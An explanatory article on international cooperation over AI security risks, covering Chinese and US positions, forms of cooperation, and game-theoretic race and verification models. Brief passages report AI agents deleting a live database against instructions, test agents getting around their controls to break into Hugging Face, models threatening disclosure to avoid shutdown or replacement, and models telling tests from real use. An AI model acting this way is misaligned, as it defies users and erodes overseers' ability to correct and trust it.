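# International cooperation on AI security risks: China's calls for coordination and the case for an intergovernmental AI body

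## Which AI risks cross borders, and what forms cooperation can take

International cooperation on AI security risks is the attempt by states to jointly manage dangers of advanced AI that no state can manage alone. These dangers are serious harms from misuse, accidents, military use or loss of control. Proposals range from a telephone line between two capitals to a permanent organisation with inspectors, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. China's government has repeatedly called for joint action. In September 2026 its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, argued that no country or company can develop effective solutions alone, according to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The United States under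 President Donald Trump has agreed to talk to China about AI, but Trump opposes global rules for AI.

Guo's claim is true of only some AI risks. If a bank's AI system turns down loan applicants unfairly, the bank's own government can investigate, fine the bank and order it to fix the system. Cooperation matters when national enforcement isn't enough, either because harm that starts in one country reaches another or because one country's caution achieves little unless others are cautious too.

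### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program and reason across many subjects, unlike software with a single job, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese forum on internet governance, defines it more broadly. It includes leading models in specialised fields and the agents and robots that run on them, and it sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. That keeps the definition current as the technology changes, but it would be awkward in a treaty, where each party has to know in advance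 which models the rules cover.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, supplied by chips in data centres. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and the total for a training run gives a rough idea of the model's scale. Compute interests people who think about arms control because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvement comes increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work out an answer.

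A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download those numbers and run it. Once the weights are released, the developer can't recall them or see what people do with them. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. A government that keeps a dangerous capability off its own market may therefore find it on the internet within months, released by a developer in another country.

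An AI agent is a system that plans multi-step tasks and carries them out using software tools, with little human intervention.

### Four risks that one state cannot contain

The most familiar of these dangers is misuse, in which someone uses a model to break into computers or make a biological weapon. In a cyberattack, the attacker, the victim and the company that built the model may be in three different countries, with the police in each holding only part of the evidence. Qiao and colleagues report that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials, then tried to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies which indicate that groups with links to states also use AI tools in their cyber operations. Some of the governments that would have to help stop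 such attacks may therefore be involved in them.

The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help in developing such a weapon. That is much weaker evidence than a demonstrated attack would be. But an engineered pathogen would not stop at a border, so a country with strict rules would still be exposed to one developed in the country with the weakest rules.

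Autonomous agents can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes, but the damage stayed inside one firm. A year later, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Qiao and colleagues list this among the cases in which models crossed the boundaries of a test and affected real systems. They also include episodes at the American developer Anthropic, where badly configured test environments let models reach outside computers. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the US government owed no foreign government an explanation. If the platform had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the break-in was a malfunction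 or an American attack.

It is hard to say how often accidents of this kind happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards: about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The count includes deepfake fraud and disputed automated decisions as well as incidents involving agents. Qiao and colleagues caution that it depends on press coverage and collection methods, so more records do not necessarily mean more incidents.

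Military miscalculation is the danger that AI leads one armed state to misread another. An AI system could wrongly tell a commander that an attack is under way, or a defensive cyber agent could disable a network that a rival relies on for early warning. The rival would see the effect and have to guess the intention, perhaps in minutes. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, an expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank warned of both humans losing control over AI and technology-driven strategic misjudgments between great powers. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a World Internet Conference report of November 2025 that also warned of a risk to strategic stability. These are warnings rather than records of events. Much civilian work also omits the subject. Qiao and colleagues, for example, call military AI an important part of safety governance but exclude it from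 their study.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no clear path to regaining control, and they describe a "passive" version in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they stop exercising control themselves. The evidence is limited and comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. In fictional company settings designed by Anthropic's researchers, models from several developers threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. Such scenarios show what a model may do under pressure, but they are poor evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Qiao and colleagues accept that the likelihood of a catastrophe and the conditions that would trigger one remain uncertain. Testing has also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish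 tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

An AI system that escaped control and spread across networks would be a problem for every country, wherever it started. This risk also involves competition between countries, which fraud and accidents mostly do not. A country that slows down to make its AI safer gains little if a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later.

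### *Anquan* and "super intelligence"

Anyone who follows the diplomacy in English will run into two confusions of vocabulary, one Chinese and one American.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". Specialists writing in English often distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it can withstand technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. Translators from Chinese therefore have to decide how to translate *anquan*. In the English translation of the Chinese *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translator noted that either word was possible and used "security" for most of the text. When DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December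 2024, the English version used "AI safety and security", according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

Two English versions of one speech can therefore differ without either being wrong, and the wording can vary even within one article. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), about a summit in November 2026, describes the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, as urging "safety" coordination in its headline and action on "security" risks in the line beneath. The difference in wording is not a sound basis for conclusions about Chinese policy.

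Chinese officials use the word *anquan* to cover both censorship and the risk of losing control of AI. Standards that China's internet regulator issued in 2025 in the name of AI *anquan* list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, concludes that Beijing's first priority is political control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in a later Chinese framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Both findings can be right, so a negotiator would do well to write down the specific event that worries both sides, such as an AI agent attacking a power grid, rather than rely on the word *anquan*.

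A newer confusion comes from the United States, where Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which covers everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence, including simple systems that make predictions or recommendations. In the industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds in virtually every field. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing is therefore about AI in general, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

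### Five forms of cooperation

States can cooperate in several forms, and the useful way to tell them apart is by what each obliges a government to do.

A declaration does not oblige the governments that sign it to do anything further. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments including those of the United States and China agreed that frontier AI poses particular safety risks, including misuse and problems of control, but none had to change its laws. The summit behind the declaration also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, so cooperation without legal force still produced some common work.

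A dialogue requires governments only to attend meetings, where officials explain their policies, ask questions and learn whom to call in a crisis. Either side can cancel the next meeting without legal consequences.

An incident channel is a hotline that governments agree to use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Unless they also agree which events require a call, they are obliged only to keep the line open and answer it. The White House announced a channel with China in September 2026, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

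A treaty creates duties in international law that outlast the government that signed it, although many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. If a treaty has no means of verification, each party has to rely on its own intelligence gathering to judge whether the others comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the standard cautionary example. It bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a party from the start, secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years.

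A treaty-based organisation adds a standing body with members, organs and a budget. Examples include the IAEA and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative. The founding treaty sets members' obligations, which can range from paying a subscription to admitting foreign inspectors.

Forms of cooperation carry more legal weight as they move from declarations to organisations, but they don't necessarily have more practical effect. For example, a hotline agreement that requires a government to call within an hour of a specified event commits it to more than a treaty that contains only general promises to strengthen cooperation.

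### Five jobs for an international body

An international AI body could do any of five jobs, and each asks something different of the states that take part.

| Job | What the body would do | What states would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Pass on alerts about serious AI incidents to the governments at risk | Prompt and honest reports of embarrassing events |
| Assess | Gather and weigh the evidence on what models can do and how dangerous they are | Test results, data and experts' time |
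| Set standards | Agree common tests, safety measures and danger thresholds | Willingness to change domestic rules |
| Inspect | Check by its own means whether states keep their commitments | Access to data centres, records or models |
| Enforce | Make a state that breaks the rules pay a price | Willingness to punish a partner, and to accept punishment |

Inspection is one means of verification, which is checking whether a state keeps its commitments without relying on its word alone. Qiao and colleagues propose a similar set of joint tasks: coordinated safety tests, verification of safety commitments, incident reporting with joint response, arrangements for agents and open models, and help for countries that lack expertise. They do not include punishing states, which makes sense in a document that seeks wide agreement, but rules without enforcement last only as long as each party finds it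 in its interest to keep them.

Even warning, the least intrusive task, requires governments to hear about accidents at home. Qiao and colleagues reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Assessment is difficult because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

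Different risks also call for different forms of cooperation. A quick warning could help contain a runaway agent or keep a general from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. It would do little to stop a terrorist with a downloaded model, so common standards on what developers may release matter more for that risk. Preventing loss of control might require rival states to hold back together, and each would want evidence, from inspectors or a similar source, that the other was doing so.

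### Where things stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have the Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel, which they agreed to in September. WAICO also exists, and *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) reported that Xi announced its creation in July. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the *International AI Safety Report* is in its second edition, and governments such as Britain's run institutes that test frontier models. EconoTimes reported that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged China and the United States to address AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it.

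## Why rival states might restrain themselves, and why they might not

After agreeing with Xi on an AI alert system in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance makes sense if China would use an American slowdown to overtake the United States, but much less sense if China would slow down too and the danger is serious. Economists and political scientists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

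### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, explains that the popular argument "if we don't build it, they will" has this form, and then disputes it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the argument into a small model for the American research organisation RAND. Two countries want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each can develop it carefully or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both move at the same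 pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for the shared danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 25%, and both governments think the danger is small, with c at 1. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

| Small danger (c = 1) | China is careful | China accelerates |
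|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 7 by accelerating (75% of 10, plus 25% of 2, minus 1) and 6 by being careful. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by being careful. China's payoffs are the same. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful.

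Now let both governments believe that the danger is four times as great.

| Large danger (c = 4) | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Accelerating against a careful rival now brings 4 instead of 6, so neither side wants to break away from mutual restraint. But if China accelerates, the United States still does better by accelerating too, so mutual racing is just as stable as before. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

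Which game the countries are playing depends on how c compares with the gain from accelerating against a careful rival. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − x, and winning instead of losing is worth A − B, so the gain is (½ − x)(A − B), which here is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if c is above 2. A government can move from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt by coming to believe that AI is more dangerous, that finishing second is less disastrous, or that cutting corners adds little speed.

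In the stag hunt, each government also has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. With these numbers, restraint is the better bet when that likelihood exceeds 2/c, where c is the danger. The likelihood has to be above 50% at a danger of 4 but only above 20% at a danger of 10, so fear of AI can partly make up for a lack of trust.

Several authors think the situation is actually a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also arrive at a stag hunt after raising the payoff for mutual restraint in their table from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation would reduce the risks of a race. Participants in this debate agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which payoffs to assign to each outcome.

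RAND's model may make restraint look harder than it is, because it assumes that both countries suffer the full harm once either accelerates, so neither gains by being careful alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the danger depend on the winner's precautions. A state that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses to make its work safe and still wins has none. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, which it sets at 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, its formulas produce a race if the harm is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

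None of this shows what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger has risen since 2023, citing the Bletchley summit, open letters by scientists and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. But polls of the American public are weak evidence of what the few officials who would decide think. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials may overestimate how likely China is to race, and in a stag hunt that mistake is enough to start a race.

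The clearest statements of stag-hunt preferences come from company heads. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

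### More teams and better-informed rivals

The world has more than two AI developers, and they know something about one another's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how both facts affect the danger. In its model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that its AI works equals the team's safety level, and if the AI fails, there is a disaster.

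A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A high value of the parameter μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

When n teams race to build AI without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level times e, the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also makes the team's own AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution.

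With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information does harm because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. Less hostility helps. With two teams, halving it lowers the 33% figure to 19% and the 42% figure to 23%.

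Extra teams can, however, reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

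This is not an argument against inspection, because the model covers only what teams know about capabilities. The teams have no agreement to keep, so the model leaves out the reassurance that inspectors supply when they confirm that a rival has stopped a training run. In practice, though, the same visit might also reveal how far behind the rival is.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how a race depends on how quickly each side learns that the other has stopped. Their model has two firms, but they say it may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger grows too large. If the news travels very slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once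 detection is fast enough, stopping immediately is again stable.

The number of competitors also affects whether an agreement can work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. A deal between two governments would cover all of these laboratories only if none operated in other countries.

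### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that two governments have agreed to hold back, and count compliance as zero. A government that cheats without detection gains g. If the other side catches it, it loses s. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − ps on average. A government that follows its interests complies when this is negative, which means that ps is greater than (1 − p)g. Rearranged, the condition is:

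p > g / (g + s)

If a state gains g = 10 from undetected cheating and loses s = 30 when caught, it expects to gain from cheating only while the chance of detection is below 10/40, or 25%. At a 20% chance, the expected gain is 8 − 6 = 2, and at 30% it is 7 − 9 = −2. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most of it, provided the loss from being caught is large enough.

But detection does not guarantee punishment. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of Syria, which the international chemical weapons inspectorate found in violation of its obligations in 2021. The inspectorate suspended Syria's privileges, but stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Syria's supporter Russia has a veto. If a state caught cheating escaped punishment half the time and kept its gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% instead of 25% to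 deter cheating. If nobody ever punished cheating, no inspection system could deter it.

The gain matters as much as the penalty. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might set g at 90 instead of 10. With s still at 30, the threshold rises to 75%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same reasoning to an agreement between two AI powers to pause. The only punishment for cheating is that the victim starts racing again. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0, so cheating gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught. On average, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%. A government that cheated at that level would still succeed about 68% of the time, so a cautious rival would want a higher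 chance of detection.

Gan also finds that very high danger makes restraint attractive but weakens the threat to resume the race. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The victim of cheating would rather stay paused than race, and a potential cheat can foresee this, so detection deters nobody until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Agreements about very dangerous AI may therefore need a penalty other than a return to racing, such as sanctions.

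### Why detection has to come early

In the formula, p must be the chance of catching a cheat before its lead is decisive. If inspectors eventually discover 60% of secret projects, but make only a third of those discoveries that early, p is 20%. With g = 10 and s = 30, the agreement then fails.

Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for about a year, according to *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* by AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be hours or even seconds for some specific but important changes and months for others, but nobody knows yet.

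In Gan's model, the time the leader has to notice a secret project and respond can shrink during a pause even while both sides obey the rules. The leader has only as long as the follower needs to catch up. The follower starts six months behind and at first makes about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. It has fewer of these left to absorb as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so discovering it after ten months would be too late, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

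Less time means more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's main example, the two countries stop finding the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months. The agreement lasts almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never begins if monitoring costs twice as much. Deterrence is harder when the rivals have equal compute. A follower six months behind then catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

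These months are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took the basic timings from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Overtaking also might not be decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause and then restarts still reaches the most advanced AI first, so the follower's temporary lead matters only if it can use it, for example to disable the leader's data centres. The general point is more reliable, because it assumes only that hardware accumulates during a pause and that more hardware makes a secret project faster.

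Abraham and colleagues reach a related result in a version of their model with many rounds. The threat of a future race can deter countries from cheating, but only if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. As AGI gets closer, a country that cheats has less reason to worry about what happens afterwards.

### Whether a large lead is safer than an agreement

Some people think the United States should rely on a lead in AI rather than on an agreement with China. If it and its allies are far enough ahead, they can slow down to make their systems safe without needing anything from Beijing. Anthropic made a version of this case in May 2026, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. It argued that tighter limits on China's access to chips and an end to the copying of American models could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts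 on safety. The argument may still be right even though Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict.

Two of the models support the case for restraint by the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead means more caution. In Gan's calibration, a leader that pauses alone for twelve months cuts the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%.

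The leader can pause alone only until its rival catches up, which takes twelve months in the same calibration. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the second country keeps developing its own AI after that, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

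Katzke and Futerman make a different objection, which is that the motive for racing also gives rivals a motive to attack. People want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a rival that expects the same has a strong reason to stop the leader by force before it gets there. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race would make loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy at home. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* applies the argument to Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of American dominance after the Soviet collapse, and calls that hope a mirage. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic for treating its beliefs about the competition as articles of faith.

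The case for a lead is weakest on the laggard, which could cause a disaster even if the leader is careful. Roussel and colleagues find a range of conditions, which they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that laggards take more risks, though an idealised experiment is very different from a government's decision.

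A lead and an agreement may also complement each other. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead, to gain time and leverage, and developing the technology to verify agreements. The underlying report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. This seems to be the most sensible position. A bigger lead gives the leader more warning of cheating, but it can also make an agreement less attractive to the other side. Gan finds that if the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19.

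### When being ahead matters more than being safe

A deeper objection is that rivals care more about outdoing each other than about how well they do themselves. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Bessent expressed it in September 2026 when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

The objection is correct in the extreme case where each government in the stag hunt above cares only about the difference between its payoff and its rival's. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 − 6 = 0, and accelerating against a careful rival is worth 4 − 0 = 4. Such governments would race at any level of risk, because the danger harms both countries equally and so cancels out of the difference.

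Few governments are likely to be so single-minded, since their own people would be among the victims. If each government instead subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the danger has to exceed 6, rather than 2, before mutual restraint is stable. Rivalry therefore makes stable restraint much harder to achieve, but still possible if the technology is dangerous enough.

A concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to limits on what each side may build, but a much smaller one to warnings and shared test methods. Bessent's own position fits this distinction better than his remark suggests. In November 2026 he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Neither exchange would reduce the United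 States' lead by much.

### Whether talks help the laggard catch up

Critics of cooperation also worry that China would use negotiations to gain time. Talks alone don't slow American companies, which can keep training models while diplomats meet. But the worry is justified if the United States holds back first and hopes that China will follow. Gan tested a domestic rule that caps the leader's monthly risk from American-style frontier development while the follower keeps racing. The rule reduced the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raised the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the leader slowed down just when its systems were most dangerous and the follower caught up.

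A joint pause keeps the gap between the two sides the same if both really stop. But the laggard can still improve its position by building data centres to use after the pause or in a secret project. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, Gan's agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19. Negotiators worried about catch-up would therefore want to limit new chips as well as training runs.

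Some catching up may be part of a stable arrangement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms always race when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Under restraint, the firm behind keeps racing while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If the two draw level, they pause together unless they are already far beyond the safe limit. The leader is willing to wait because pressing on would endanger its own profits. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new models before releasing them, since a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

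Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But an American government that regards equality with China as defeat would not accept parity the way a firm can, since a firm can share a market with an equal and still make money.

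## What Chinese leaders have asked for since 2023

How China would behave in an AI race depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is, and on what else they want. Chinese leaders and officials made eight major statements on international AI governance between October 2023 and November 2026. None is strong evidence by itself, because a government that planned to race could also praise cooperation. The statements are more useful together, because they show which requests appear almost every time and which vary with the audience.

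### First principles, then an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN then sent the text to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists principles for all countries, and its sharpest passages are about access to technology. China argued that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It wanted developers to share AI under open-source terms. It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply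 chain. These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, which had begun to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

China asked for safety tests that match the level of risk and for AI that always remains under human control. It also asked governments to fight misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and to be prudent with military AI. It supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, but wanted countries to move gradually, by consensus, and with full respect for differences between national policies. If the institution worked by consensus, it could do only what its most reluctant member accepted. China also called for help for developing countries but did not say what it would provide.

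Li Qiang, China's premier, went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 by proposing the organisation that became WAICO, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. More than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, notes that the White House had published its own AI Action Plan only days before.

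The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) has thirteen points, most of them about economic development, including data centres, electricity and the use of AI in industry. The tenth point, on safety, proposes that countries share information about AI safety risks and develop emergency responses to them, which is the closest any of the early statements comes to an incident channel. The twelfth suggests platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, in which one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. This saves work but requires trust in foreign testers. The plan also backs two UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but it contains no specific promise by China.

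Xi took the proposal for a new organisation to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025 (Xi, 2025, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*). He hoped the organisation would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He asked for more cooperation on open-source technology and offered to work with other Asia-Pacific members to improve AI literacy and narrow the digital divide. He said AI should be beneficial, safe and fair but did not mention human control.

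### Five statements in 2026

On 17 June 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a white paper on the international order, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (State Council Information Office, 2026). In it, China said there were gaps in the rules for several fields, including AI, cyberspace and outer space. It asked all countries to develop military AI prudently, keep weapon systems under human control at all times and prevent an AI arms race. It also complained of countries that build "small yards with high walls", a play on "small yard, high fence", the American phrase for Washington's policy of tightly guarding a few sensitive technologies.

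A month later, on 17 July, Xi gave the fullest of the eight statements at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, and to constantly improve measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, described this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. Her comment appeared in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a forum hosted by Stanford University. In the same passage of the speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Beijing's term for restrictions on technology exports.

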